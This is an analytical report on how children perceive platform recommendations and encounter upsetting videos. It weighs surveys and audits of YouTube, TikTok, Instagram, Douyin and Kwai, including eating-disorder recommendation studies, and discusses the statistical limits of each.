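Some children are so suspicious online that they don't trust genuine warnings. *We're Not That Gullible!* (Renaud, Sengul and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops in seven Scottish classes of children aged 11 and 12. Teachers showed the children four screens and asked them to draw what would happen in three steps if they clicked. One screen offered free gems in a game in return for an eye scan, and another offered free Robux, the currency of the game Roblox. The third was a YouTube video with a message that dared them to skip an advertisement. The last was a real browser warning about an unsafe website.

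The children often expected trouble from both messages. Of 118 drawings about the YouTube message, 60 showed something bad happening, most often hacking, although the worst likely outcome was watching an advertisement and perhaps buying something. Many children were also suspicious of the real warning, including its "back to safety" button. One child said, "Either way, you are going to get a virus." Some of the alarming drawings may have shown what happens to people who ignore the warning, which would make the children's alarm reasonable.

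The workshops probably made the children more suspicious than usual. The instructions may have drawn their attention to risk, and children who sat together could see each other's drawings. Even so, the class's fear of the "back to safety" button suggests that the children were not too trusting.

These children mostly suspected hackers and scammers who wanted to steal money or take over accounts. They had much less to say about what an ordinary company might want from them. Renaud and colleagues report one child's remark that you might think, "It's YouTube. It's a big company. There won't be any problems." Another child came closer to the company's motives, saying that the message was trying to "guilt trip you into watching the ad". Children who imagine that online harm comes from criminals may therefore be both too suspicious and not suspicious enough, since they may look out for hackers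 but see no reason to question a list of recommended videos.

Adults are not clearly better informed than children. Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 YouTube viewers aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany. All were highly educated but had no training in computing. They knew YouTube had a recommender but had a limited understanding of how it worked. However, they recognised that the company's policies could affect what they saw, which relatively few of the UK children mentioned when explaining recommendations.

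Other adults knew even less in two mid-2010s studies of Facebook users cited by Alvarado and colleagues. In one study 37.5% of participants knew that software selected the posts in their feeds, and in the other fewer than 25% did. When a friend's posts were missing, some users thought the friend had chosen to hide them. Those studies are old and about a different platform, but they make it unlikely that immaturity is the main reason children don't understand recommenders. The software works out of sight, and most people of any age don't need to know about it until something goes wrong.

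### Doubts that interviews miss

Children may also question recommendations more than they tell researchers. A girl who sees a strange preview image, wonders why it is there and scrolls past has questioned a recommendation in about a second, and she probably won't remember it in an interview a week later. The UK researchers also asked mostly about data, and a child who has no opinion about data may still have a firm opinion about a particular video, such as one with a creepy doll in it.

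Children also have reasons to keep doubts to themselves. A boy might not tell an adult that YouTube shows him odd things because he worries about losing access to it. The parents in the UK study left the room before the interviews, which should have helped, but an unfamiliar researcher was still recording the screen.

Other features of that study would have made the children seem more critical than average. The families lived mostly around London and a university city, and parents who volunteered may have been unusually interested in data. Some children said they had talked about data with their parents or at school, and these children generally understood more. It's therefore hard to say whether the interviews overstated or understated how often children have doubts. Asking children to think aloud as they scroll through their own recommendations would give a better estimate, although it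 might prompt them to question recommendations they would otherwise accept.

### When accepting a suggestion is reasonable

Children who accept a suggestion without asking about it may simply be making good use of their time. Questioning takes effort, and most videos turn out to be fine. If we consider only wasted time, the benefit is roughly:

time saved by questioning = chance the video is bad × time it would waste × chance that questioning reveals the problem

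As an invented example, suppose that one suggestion in 20 wastes ten minutes, and that thinking about each suggestion first would catch half of the bad ones. Questioning would then save an average of 15 seconds per video (1/20 × 600 × 1/2), so a child who needs longer than that to think about each suggestion would save time by just pressing play. In a feed of 20-second clips, where a bad suggestion wastes only 20 seconds, questioning would save half a second per clip, which is barely enough time to think about the suggestion.

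Questioning a recommendation is more worthwhile when more is at stake. A frightening video can keep a child awake at night, and a disguised advertisement can lead a child to spend a month's pocket money. Children have more reason to be careful with an unfamiliar creator or a video made to sell something than with the next episode of a series.

The calculation also leaves out how reasonable choices add up. A child who watches 20-second clips for six hours sees 1,080 of them, and could be right not to question any one clip but still regret the six hours. In a short-video feed, it is probably more useful for children to ask whether they want to carry on than why they were shown a particular clip.

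Children also have less reason to question a recommendation if they have no way to find out the answer. A ten-year-old who wonders why YouTube has recommended a video can guess that it is related to what they watched before, but can't check. In the UK interviews, 41 of the 48 children wanted to know more about how platforms used their data, and some wanted to see how YouTube had selected a particular video or advertisement for them. One child said that school had taught them not to give out their age or personal details, but that they didn't know what to do when it came to "these subtle movements from YouTube".

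## Upsetting videos in children's own accounts

Children who rarely ask why a platform chose a video can still say which videos bothered them. Their accounts are easier to follow if we separate three qualities that people often confuse. A video is unexpected if the child neither looked for it nor anticipated it. It is unsuitable if somebody, usually an adult, judges it wrong for a child of that age. It is upsetting if it leaves the child frightened, disgusted, sad or uncomfortable, which only the child can know.

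A video can have any one of these qualities without the others. For example, the 12-year-old did not expect to find a cluster of piano videos on a map of their own viewing, but the videos were suitable for anyone and caused no distress.

A 13-year-old who searches for Bombardiro Crocodilo, a character from a craze for AI-generated videos, knows what to expect and will probably laugh. But many adults would call the video unsuitable because it contains offensive words and references to war (Schiavo and Andrao, 2026, *Talking About Brainrot*).

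*In their own words* (Livingstone, Kirwil and colleagues, 2014) quotes a nine-year-old French girl who felt upset and sad after seeing pictures of people with physical deformities in Chernobyl. A teacher might show the same pictures in class, and a child who had looked up the disaster would expect to see something like them.

Adults and children judge content differently enough to produce very different statistics. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 1,625 UK children aged 11 to 17. In the previous four weeks, 24% had seen something online that they considered inappropriate and that made them feel upset, scared or uncomfortable. When given a list of content that UK law treats as harmful to children, including pornography, bullying, violence and dangerous stunts, 73% recalled seeing at least one item.

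At least 49% of the children therefore recalled something on the list without reporting anything upsetting. Some probably remembered it only when prompted by the list, and others may not have minded it. The first question would also miss the girl who saw the Chernobyl pictures, because it covered only content that children found both inappropriate and upsetting.

### What children say bothers them

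The largest collection of answers in children's own words dates from 2010, when interviewers visited 25,142 internet users aged 9 to 16 across Europe and asked, "What things on the internet would bother people of about your age?" Each child wrote an answer in private and sealed it in an envelope before hearing any other question about risk. Livingstone and colleagues found that 38% of the children, or 9,636, named at least one risk. The share ranged from 73% in Denmark to 4% in Spain, which may reflect differences in the interviews as much as differences among the children.

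Pornography made up 21% of the risks children named and violence 18%. Concern about violence was highest at ages nine and ten. Many of the videos that shocked children showed real events, such as car accidents or an execution, and they were particularly upset when the victims were animals, disabled people or other children. About one child in eight expressed a feeling. Violence mostly frightened these children, while pornography more often disgusted them.

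Of the 4,363 children who connected a risk to a particular kind of service, 32% named video-sharing sites, more than any other kind. That is about 1,400 children, or 6% of everyone interviewed. The category included pornographic video sites as well as YouTube, so the figure for YouTube alone would be lower.

Only 51 of the 15,444 risks children named in 2010 concerned spending too much time online. In Ofcom's recent research, 37% of children aged 8 to 17 said their screen time was too high. Children are far more likely to agree with a complaint when asked about it directly than to raise it themselves, but TikTok also did not exist in 2010.

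Newer surveys ask children whether something has upset them, which gets closer to their own experience than asking what "would bother" people their age. The table includes an Irish survey by the charity CyberSafeKids, reported by The Journal (2024), and the latest results from EU Kids Online (2026), the research network behind the 2010 interviews.

| Survey | Children | Share bothered or upset | Video platforms they named |
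|---|---|---|---|
| EU Kids Online, 2025–26 | 28,465 aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries | 23% in the past month | No breakdown in the published summary |
| Ofcom, late 2025 | 1,625 aged 11 to 17 in the UK | 24% in the past four weeks | TikTok 53%, YouTube 36% |
| CyberSafeKids, 2023–24 | Over 7,000 in Ireland | 25% at ages 8 to 12, 21% at ages 12 to 14 | YouTube 37% at ages 8 to 12, TikTok 30% at ages 12 to 14 |

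The platform figures need careful interpretation. Ofcom's figures come from the 1,196 children who recalled anything on its list of harmful content, whether or not it upset them, and cover posts and comments as well as videos. They largely reflect how many children use each service. In a pilot with 190 primary school children aged 8 to 11, those who recalled violence, bullying or similar content named the game Roblox (60%) more often than YouTube (48%).

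EU Kids Online reports that the share of children who had been bothered or upset in the past month rose from 7% in 2020 to 23% in its new survey. In the new survey, 40% had come across gory or violent images. The rise is large, but two surveys can't show whether children are seeing worse things, spending more time where they might see them, or finding it easier to say that something upset them.

None of these figures measures lasting harm. In 2010, an 11-year-old Irish boy wrote about something scary he saw at a friend's house, adding, "I can't get it out of my head." The memory had stayed with him until the interview, but nobody asked him again a year later. In *Was bedeutet es heute wirklich, mit dem Internet aufzuwachsen?*, Lampert and O'Neill (2026), two members of the EU Kids Online team, stress that encountering a risk online does not necessarily lead to harm. They add that the effect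 depends partly on the child's circumstances and ability to cope.

### How the videos reached them

Children in Ofcom's survey most often said they had come across harmful content in their personal feeds (35%). Other routes were comments (21%), online games (13%), group chats (10%) and livestreams (9%). Only 1% had searched for it, according to Our Safer Schools (2026), a UK safeguarding service. It concludes that the cause is what algorithms show children rather than children's own searches.

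The survey supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Children rarely reported searching for harmful content, though some may not have wanted to admit it. They saw the content in their feeds, but that doesn't show why it was there. A feed may include posts from friends and accounts the child follows, and children would see more of almost everything there because they spend far more time scrolling than searching. A boy who never searches for fights but watches each one to the end may also get more of them.

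The few individual accounts give a better idea of each route. The clearest case of a recommendation is the ten-year-old in the koala groups who described "really freaky" videos coming up in autoplay. A girl interviewed for Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives Wave 10*, a study of 21 children in late 2023, came across "spit painting" and didn't like it. In these videos, a creator spits on their fingers and wipes the screen as if painting the viewer's face. Spit painting is a form of ASMR, a genre of soft sounds and close-up attention that several girls in the study used to relax. The researchers found that a few clicks could lead from ordinary ASMR to more sexual material, but they don't say whether the girl's clip was recommended to her.

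Children who search for something can still be surprised by what they find. A nine-year-old Irish girl in the 2010 interviews was looking for a game when pictures of naked people appeared. A ten-year-old British boy chose the action section of a games website and saw a trailer for *Alien vs. Predator*, which disturbed him because it was so gory. An adult would count a film trailer as an advertisement, but a child may remember it as a frightening video.

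Friends also show children upsetting videos, and changing the recommender would not stop that. A 15-year-old Swedish boy wrote that a mate had shown him a video of an execution, which was "not fun, but insane." According to Livingstone and colleagues, children pass links around as dares, and a child who refuses to look risks being left out. Citing the 2026 EU Kids Online results, the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that a growing number of Italian children deliberately seek out hateful content.

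### "Brainrot" videos: funny, boring or frightening?

AI-generated videos could easily upset children, because many look strange and some are violent. Schiavo and Andrao studied a popular kind called Italian Brainrot, which spread in early 2025. These videos show an AI-generated creature with a mock-Italian name while a synthetic voice recites nonsense about it. The creature is typically a cross between an animal and a household object, food or weapon.

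In May 2025, 89 pupils aged 12 to 14 from five school classes in the Italian province of Trento filled in a paper questionnaire in about 20 minutes. They did this before a lesson on AI, so the lesson could not influence their answers. All but two knew the videos, mostly from YouTube (69%) and TikTok (38%), and 22% had seen them on WhatsApp, where people usually send each other things.

The pupils could choose several words for how the videos usually made them feel.

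| Feeling | Pupils, out of 87 |
|---|---|
| Amused | 63 |
| Bored | 14 |
| Confused | 13 |
| Curious | 11 |
| Interested | 10 |
| Scared | 4 |

Schiavo and Andrao counted boredom and confusion as negative feelings, and by that measure 29 pupils had at least one negative reaction. At least 25 of them did not say they were scared. A headline that a third of pupils reacted negatively to AI-generated videos would be accurate but misleading, because being bored by a video is not much of a hardship.

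The pupils also listed every character they could remember, and the researchers looked up the videos. They marked a video as explicit if it contained a swear word, insult or blasphemy, and as violent if it dealt with violence or sensitive subjects such as war, sex or disability. Of the 44 brainrot videos they analysed, 11 were explicit, violent or both. These included two of the best known, Tralalero Tralala (named by 59 pupils) and Bombardiro Crocodilo (named by 51), which each had explicit language and violent themes. One pupil said the swearing "is what makes it enjoyable".

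These Italian pupils understood words that would sound like nonsense to a child who doesn't speak Italian, so the same video could be offensive in one country and harmless in another. The study doesn't show which videos scared the four pupils, or how younger children react. Several pupils thought the videos appealed particularly to younger children, and a six-year-old may be less sure that a crocodile bomber isn't real. The schools chose the classes, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

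### Closing it, watching on, telling someone or keeping quiet

Most children seem to deal with unpleasant content quickly and alone. The most common response in Ofcom's survey was to ignore it or scroll past (47%). Some children did this and also took action. In total, 59% took some action, such as pressing a "not interested" button (15%), reporting the content to the platform (12%) or blocking an account (11%). A 15-year-old Norwegian girl in the 2010 interviews thought a ten-year-old might find it "gross" to end up on a pornographic site, while an older child would just close it.

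Scrolling past an upsetting video is sensible, but it gives the platform very little information. A recommender may record only a short viewing time, which looks the same whether the child was frightened or bored.

Some children keep watching videos that upset them. Livingstone and colleagues describe earlier research on young people testing how much horror they can take, and on children who try to see films meant for older viewers but look away when something shocking happens. These children expect to be frightened and partly want to be. A recommender that measures viewing time could count their horrified fascination as enjoyment, which it may partly be.

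Telling an adult is less common but may be increasing. In Ofcom's survey, 15% of children told an adult about harmful content, up from 10% earlier in 2025, and the share among 11- and 12-year-olds rose from 9% to 21%. The Irish survey asked about times when harmful content or unwanted contact had bothered, confused or upset children. Of those aged 8 to 12, 55% did not tell a parent, compared with 63% of those aged 12 to 14, according to Careers News. Children are probably more likely to mention something that upset them than something they only recognised from a list, which may be why the Irish figures imply that a larger share told an adult.

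More children feel able to talk to their parents about upsetting things than actually do. Lampert and O'Neill report that more than three-quarters of children in the 2026 European survey could discuss such things with their parents, while 22% found it difficult. Some children keep quiet because they fear their parents will restrict their internet access, which can seem worse than the video.

Others expect adults not to understand. When Schiavo and Andrao asked whom the pupils had talked to about brainrot videos, 77 of the 87 named only other children and eight included adults. When asked later whether they had ever talked about the videos with an adult, 48 said yes, so their first answers probably reflect whom they usually talk to. Only 30 had tried to explain the videos, and 22 of those pupils described a bad experience, often because the adult was baffled or called the videos stupid.

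The researchers also asked 87 teachers, of whom only 11 had heard of Italian Brainrot. After watching one example without violence or swearing, 45 wanted to learn more, 25 called it a waste of time and four found it funny. Only six pupils had said adults were curious. The pupils may have underestimated adults, but these teachers had signed up for a course on AI, so they were probably more curious than most.

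Schiavo and Andrao suggest that pupils with only negative feelings about the videos tended not to discuss them with adults. None of the 18 pupils in that group was among the eight who said they talked to adults about the videos. With so few pupils, this would happen by chance about one time in seven, so a larger group would have to be asked before relying on it. The possibility matters because a parent who hears only about the funny videos wouldn't know that others were frightening.

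### Why most children still say they are happy

None of the children in the UK YouTube interviews called their experience negative, even those who had seen "weird" videos. Larger surveys have had similar results. In research before the UK's new child-safety rules, 91% of children aged 8 to 17 were happy with what they did online, though seven in ten of those aged 11 to 17 had recently come across harmful content, according to *Younger internet users wary of social media but mostly happy with experiences*. More recently, 81% said they felt safe and happy on social media at least most of the time, the technology news site DIGIT reported.

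These answers are compatible because an upsetting video can be memorable and still be a tiny part of what a child watches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 children each watch 20 videos a day for 30 days, and that 230 of them see one upsetting video:

share of videos that upset somebody = 230 ÷ (1,000 × 20 × 30) ≈ 0.04%

Nearly a quarter of the children saw an upsetting video, but only about one viewing in 2,600 was upsetting. A child who saw one and is asked about YouTube as a whole will reasonably think of the other 599 videos they watched that month. Children may also have forgotten the upsetting video, got over it quickly, or decided that odd videos are just part of being online.

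Teenagers make similar overall judgements about social media. In a 2026 EU survey, 48% thought it had a positive influence on their wellbeing and 18% a negative one, according to the European Commission. Yet The Brussels Times' *EU panel warns of shocking adolescent screen time habits, mental health risks* reported that nearly one in three said it had left them feeling stressed, sad or socially excluded. At least some of them must have felt this way without thinking social media was bad for them overall. They may be right if it also keeps them in touch with friends.

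A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor way to detect upsetting videos. If one bad video a month lowered a child's rating of a platform by one point out of ten, an increase in the share of upset children from 7% to 23% would lower the average rating by only 0.16 points. A platform could easily miss such a small drop, or a slight improvement in everyone else's recommendations could offset it. YouTube uses surveys to judge whether viewers enjoy its recommendations, but a high average score would not show that those recommendations rarely frighten children.

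Ofcom's measures moved in different directions during 2025, so the apparent trend depends on which one is used. Between spring and the end of the year, the share of children who reported inappropriate and upsetting content fell from 29% to 24%. But the share who were always or mostly happy that what they saw suited their age also fell, from 81% to 74%, and the share who recalled something on the list of harmful content barely changed. To find out what a recommender contributes, researchers would need to ask children about a particular video that upset them, including whether they had searched for it, a friend had sent it or it had started playing by itself.

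## How often recommenders show children unsuitable videos

Surveys show how many children remember an upsetting video, but they miss the recommendations children scrolled past and forgot. Researchers therefore run audits, in which they use their own accounts or searches and record what a recommender shows. The best-known results for young viewers range from 3.5% to 40.6%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers ran the audits and what they counted.

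### How an audit works

Most audits follow the same steps:

1. The researchers create an account with a chosen age, country and parental settings, or use a browser that isn't signed in.
2. They follow a script, such as scrolling without reacting, searching for set words, or liking videos on one subject.
3. They record the videos the recommender offers.
4. People or software compare each video with a written definition of "harmful" or "inappropriate".
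5. They divide the number that fit the definition by the total.

How often an account is shown unsuitable videos depends on its settings as well as its age. When Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026) registered YouTube accounts as 13-year-olds for *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, the site asked for a parent to choose restrictions. The researchers picked the loosest ones to imitate a child with little supervision. Stricter settings could have produced a lower rate at the same age.

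The script an account follows can matter even more. An account that only scrolls shows what a recommender offers a new user, while one that has watched dieting videos shows what it offers someone who seems interested in dieting. Some real children resemble each of these, but a rate from the dieting account doesn't apply to a child who watches football. Older research mostly left out viewing history. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, examined 23 studies of YouTube's recommender and problematic content, and only four accounted for personalisation.

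Researchers code videos, or sort them into categories, so they can count the unsuitable ones. They may judge the whole video or only its preview image, and they may count only serious material or anything a cautious parent might object to. The coders are nearly always adults, and Eltaher and colleagues acknowledge that adults may read a joke or a threat differently from a teenager.

Even a careful audit records only what the recommender offered, not whether a child would have watched it or minded it. Results also go out of date quickly. Eltaher and colleagues cite 2025 research that found audits of TikTok in particular are often hard to reproduce, because the recommender, the trends and the app's design keep changing. Platforms can also spot crude test accounts, which may then receive unusual feeds.

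### Two audits that began with a search

Papadamou and colleagues published an early audit of YouTube in 2020. They started from searches suitable for toddlers, such as *Peppa Pig*, and followed the recommendations for ten steps. The chance of encountering an inappropriate video was 3.5%, according to Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*.

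To study what older children look for, Radesky and colleagues opened YouTube in January 2022 without signing in, using an unused laptop and Wi-Fi router so that earlier browsing couldn't affect the results. They entered 12 searches popular with children of primary school age, including *Minecraft*, *Roblox*, *MrBeast* and *try not to laugh*. For each search, they played the first video that wasn't an advertisement and saved the screen of 12 suggestions that appeared at the end. They then used a random number to choose which suggestion to play next, and repeated this until they had 20 screens per search, or 2,880 preview images in all.

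Trained students coded the images for six features, marking each as absent, mild or clear. Violence, peril or pranks appeared in 40.6% of the images and something creepy or bizarre in 44.6%. On average, a child looking at a screen of 12 suggestions would have seen about five images with violence, peril or pranks.

This broad definition covered blood and dead bodies, but also pranks, any weapon, and dangerous substances such as lava, which is common in *Minecraft*. The students marked 30.9% of the images as mild and only 9.7% as clear, or about one image per screen.

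The 3.5% for toddlers is the chance of at least one inappropriate video in ten steps, so it can't be compared directly with the 40.6%. If every step carried the same independent risk, the chance per video would be about 0.36%, making the gap between the two studies more than a hundredfold. A gap that large more likely reflects the kinds of videos involved than a decline in YouTube over two years. *Peppa Pig* leads to other cartoons for small children, which Radesky and colleagues suggest YouTube may have labelled and filtered well. Gaming and comedy videos usually count as general-audience content, with fewer limits on what the recommender can place beside them.

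The coding also differed. Radesky and colleagues judged preview images without watching the videos. Creators design these images to look more dramatic than the videos, so a frightening image may lead to a dull video about a haunted *Roblox* house. The image still matters because a child sees it without choosing to play anything. But since the 40.6% figure comes from preview images, it would be wrong to quote it as the share of videos that were violent.

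### What the evidence says about "rabbit holes"

A "rabbit hole" is a chain of recommendations that becomes more extreme as a viewer follows it. Radesky and colleagues found no significant trend in violence, peril, pranks or creepy images over the 20 steps, although they had predicted that problematic images would become more common. Images with loud colours and large lettering became slightly more common, and gender stereotypes became less common.

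This is good evidence against the simplest version of the idea, in which YouTube leads everyone towards worse videos whatever they pick. It is much weaker evidence about a child who likes being scared, because Radesky and colleagues clicked images at random. They point out that choosing the frightening images each time might have produced more of them. They had considered always clicking the most eye-catching image, but so many were eye-catching that they couldn't agree on a rule. The problematic images were also common from the start, which left less room for an increase.

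Yesilada and Lewandowsky reviewed 23 studies of YouTube's recommender. Fourteen implicated it in leading to problematic content, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. Most of the studies were about extremism, conspiracy theories or false medical claims, and only four looked at content unsafe for children. The review counted the recommender as responsible if it led from harmless videos to problematic ones or from one problematic video to another. The second is much easier to find, because a recommender that suggests similar videos will do it by default.

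Audits of TikTok that ran for longer did find increases. Eltaher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Regehr and colleagues in which the likelihood of seeing misogynistic videos rose fourfold in five days. Eltaher and colleagues also describe an Amnesty International test with 40 accounts set up to look like those of 13-year-olds. Within five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown on the accounts used to signal an interest in mental health were potentially harmful.

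These results are more consistent with a recommender that responds to each viewer's interests than with one that steers everyone toward the same kind of video. Such a recommender would still be a concern for children who are already anxious about their bodies, because it would change their feeds in response to their interests.

### Accounts aged 13 and 18

Eltaher and colleagues compared what teenagers and young adults are shown on three short-video feeds: TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels. They created 20 accounts, two for each combination of age, platform and behaviour. They played 300 videos on each account for about 20 seconds each, skipping any that weren't in English. They only scrolled with half the TikTok and YouTube accounts, and with the other half they also searched twice during the session. They didn't test searching on Instagram because its website mostly returned user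 profiles.

| Feed and behaviour | Harmful videos, age 13 | Harmful videos, age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts, scrolling only | 15.00% | 8.17% |
| YouTube Shorts, with searches | 8.00% | 8.33% |
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.83% | 5.67% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.83% | 4.67% |
| Instagram Reels, scrolling only | 14.17% | 8.17% |

The younger accounts received more harmful videos in four of the five comparisons, the opposite of what age protections should achieve. The size of the difference is less certain. The paper reports a total of 3,000 videos, but 20 accounts with 300 each would make 6,000, and the percentages fit the larger total. If 6,000 is right, the 13-year-old accounts that only scrolled TikTok received 47 harmful videos and the 18-year-old accounts received 34, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap on YouTube, 90 against 49, is too large to be chance if each video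 was selected independently. But all 90 came from two accounts, and one unusual account could have received many of them.

Searching probably did not protect 13-year-olds from harmful videos on YouTube, even though the table shows a rate of 8% for accounts that searched and 15% for those that did not. Before making any searches, the first group scrolled through 100 videos exactly as the others did, and only 7% were harmful. The researchers then searched for ordinary words such as "football" and "make-up", and the rate barely changed, at 6.5% over the next 100 videos. It rose to 10.5% after riskier searches, including "fasting" and "unalive", a word people use online for suicide.

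The timings have the same problem. On YouTube, the first harmful video appeared after an average of 3 minutes 6 seconds for the scrolling accounts and 1 minute 28 seconds for the searching accounts. At 20 seconds a video, the searching accounts made their first search after more than half an hour. Both sets of accounts had behaved the same way until then, so their behaviour can't explain the twofold difference in timing.

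The "harmful" label also covered a wide range of videos. Low-severity examples included a comedian joking about political revolutions and a parody of a podcast, while high-severity ones included a man flaunting that he was drunk while driving and an aggressive rant full of racial slurs. On the YouTube accounts set to age 13 that only scrolled, about 0.5% of videos were of medium severity and none were of high severity, so almost all of the 15% was mild material that many 13-year-olds would find funny or ignore. Eltaher and colleagues worry that repeated mild exposure could make children less sensitive to harm, but they describe the evidence for this as largely correlational.

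The checking procedure may have affected the rates too. One person judged every video, and a second person reviewed only those the first had called harmful. This would catch videos wrongly called harmful, but nobody rechecked the rest for harmful videos the first person had missed.

### How many coders must object?

*Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,492 short videos from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The videos came from an audit in April and May 2023 that used 396 profiles representing 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds and 16-year-olds struggling with their mental health. Thirty-two coders judged whether each video was clearly intended for children, whether it was "problematic" for under-13s by film-rating standards, and whether it was "mentally distressing".

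A video counted as problematic or distressing if even one coder said so, which greatly increased the number of flagged videos. Coders' ratings of distress averaged 0.17, where 1 would mean that every coder had flagged the video. If the coders had always agreed, 17% of videos would have had a flag. Of the 1,676 videos whose captions the researchers could analyse, 833 had one, or about half. The difference is mostly due to disagreement between coders.

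The captions help explain the disagreement. The researchers used software to group the distressing videos by topic. The largest group, "fear-inducing content", contained a true-crime video about a death, but also a video of pythons hatching. Another group covered luxury lifestyles, on the theory that such videos make young people feel inadequate, and included one of somebody making a $2,000 pizza for a celebrity client. A person could reasonably call the pizza video distressing for a child whose family is short of money, but it probably wouldn't distress most children.

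By the same rule, 719 videos were intended for children, and 259 of those (36%) were also problematic or distressing. The two labels for a video may have come from different coders, so this doesn't mean that a third of children's videos are unsafe. The study is more useful for describing unsafe videos than for counting them. Unsafe videos were darker and less colourful than others and had fewer happy faces, and the distressing ones attracted fewer views and likes from viewers of all ages.

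Two of the researchers, Jingwen Zhang and Drew Cingel, disclose ties to ongoing litigation over social media, including paid consulting or advisory work. This is a reason to look closely at choices that raise the number of unsafe videos, such as counting a video as unsafe when only one coder objected to it. The paper states this rule, so readers can take it into account.

### Teenage accounts on Douyin and Kwai

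*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of this kind, studied the short-video apps Douyin and Kwai in China, using accounts that represented teenagers aged 12 to 17. Three kinds of account started with no history. The others were first used to like 10 to 20 ordinary videos, on subjects such as campus life, and to follow 30 to 50 typical creators, a pattern the researchers took from their survey of 683 adolescents. After that, the accounts were used only to watch videos.

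In July, October and December 2025 the accounts collected 168,165 recommended videos. That was too many for the researchers to watch, so they trained an AI model on 3,510 videos that people had labelled, half of them harmful. The model analysed each video's title, frames, speech and on-screen text, and flagged 10,268 videos (6.11%) as harmful.

That figure may be too high, because the model makes mistakes and most videos in a real feed are harmless. In testing it found 92.00% of the harmful videos but also flagged 3.43% of the harmless ones. If it made errors at the same rate in the teenagers' feeds, the share of videos that were really harmful would be

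(6.11 − 3.43) ÷ (92.00 − 3.43) ≈ 3.0%

and about half the flags would be false alarms. Zhou and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 further videos. The error rates from that test would bring the estimate down to 1.9%. On the other hand, the harmless videos in the tests may have been unusually hard to classify, in which case 6.11% is closer to the truth. The researchers could settle this by having people check a random sample of the flagged videos from the feeds.

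Their definition was narrower than that of Eltaher and colleagues, covering only videos that featured or targeted adolescents. The flagged videos were also more serious. Sexualised videos of minors accounted for 53.2% of them, often showing suggestive poses or dances under an innocent caption. Life-threatening stunts accounted for 16.8%, and smoking, drinking and other unhealthy behaviour for 10.4%. A 6% rate consisting mainly of such material would be worse than a 15% rate consisting mainly of tasteless jokes.

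An account's age and gender made little difference to the videos it received. Harmful videos fell by more than 75% after a government crackdown in 2025, so the average of 6.11% does not reflect the rate either before or after it. When accounts opened the comments under harmful videos, harmful recommendations rose by 50% within 24 hours, which suggests that reading comments, without liking or posting anything, may be enough to change a feed. The apps' Youth Mode blocked all the harmful videos, but only 30% to 41% of the surveyed teenagers had adopted it.

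### The eating-disorder figures

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that YouTube was still recommending eating-disorder videos to teenage girls. The reports were based on *Up Next*, a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The study's main finding was that one in nine recommendations to girls contained harmful eating-disorder content, according to *What I Wish I'd Never Seen*, the group's appeal for personal stories.

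For *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate simulated a 13-year-old girl looking at eating-disorder videos and recorded the top ten suggestions in the Up Next panel each time. CBS News reported that 344 of the 1,000 recommendations were harmful, meaning that they promoted or glamorised eating disorders, contained bullying about weight or showed behaviour that a viewer could imitate. A wider group of 638 concerned eating disorders or weight loss, and 50 involved self-harm or suicide.

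The group's 2026 study simulated 13-year-old girls in the US, the UK and the EU, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026). Some coverage gave different numbers because it focused on one country. Geekweek Interia's *Badacze alarmują*, a Polish article based on the BBC's story, describes a UK account used to watch several videos about diets and body shape. The researchers then examined 100 recommendations and found that one in ten was harmful, down from a quarter two years earlier. With only 100 recommendations, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 17%, so the UK figure of one in ten is effectively the same as the overall figure of one in nine.

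These figures come from accounts that had already shown an interest in dieting, so they don't describe what YouTube recommends to an ordinary 13-year-old. The question was what YouTube would recommend next to a girl with that interest, which matters because such videos are most likely to hurt girls like her. It would be far from true to say that one in nine videos recommended to girls in general promotes eating disorders.

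The fall from a third to a ninth is large enough to take seriously, but its cause is harder to establish. The group said that regulation and the platform's own measures may be improving safety, and Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do* (2026) notes that YouTube was already acting against such videos when the 2024 study came out. In 2026, accounts in the US had similar results to those in the UK, although the British and European laws don't apply in the US. YouTube may have made the same changes everywhere in response to those laws, or for reasons of its own. The study also found that crisis support panels did not appear consistently where they were most needed.

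YouTube responded that users' safety was its "top priority", as Howse (2026) reported in *YouTube calls safety ‘top priority’ after study into child eating-disorder content*. The company could mean this and still recommend such videos, so its response doesn't show whether the one-in-nine figure is right. An independent team could check the figure by repeating the test with the same searches and definitions.

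The same group, now the Center for Countering Digital Harm, studied what TikTok recommends to boys in December 2026. For *The Looks Trap*, its researchers registered six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the US, the UK and Ireland, and paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. They recorded 6,781 posts over two hours of scrolling, according to Faisal (2026), writing for the technology news site Paktechstan. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's policies, according to the Center's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*.

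One account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes. The time to a first harmful video depends on how fast the researchers scroll, so it is comparable only between audits with the same scrolling speed. If all six accounts ran for the full two hours, they saw a new post about every six seconds, or roughly 75 posts in eight minutes. The accounts of Eltaher and colleagues would have seen 24 in the same time.

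When the researchers simulated worsening body anxiety, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm. This ratio doesn't show how common the videos were, since an increase from one to 19 would produce it as well as an increase from 20 to 380. But it is the clearest example here of scripted behaviour affecting recommendations, because the registered age stayed at 13 throughout while the behaviour changed.

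### From one video to a whole session

A rate per video can sound small until a child watches many videos. Suppose that 1% of recommended videos are unsuitable and a child watches 30. The chance that a single video is fine is 0.99, so

chance of at least one unsuitable video = 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

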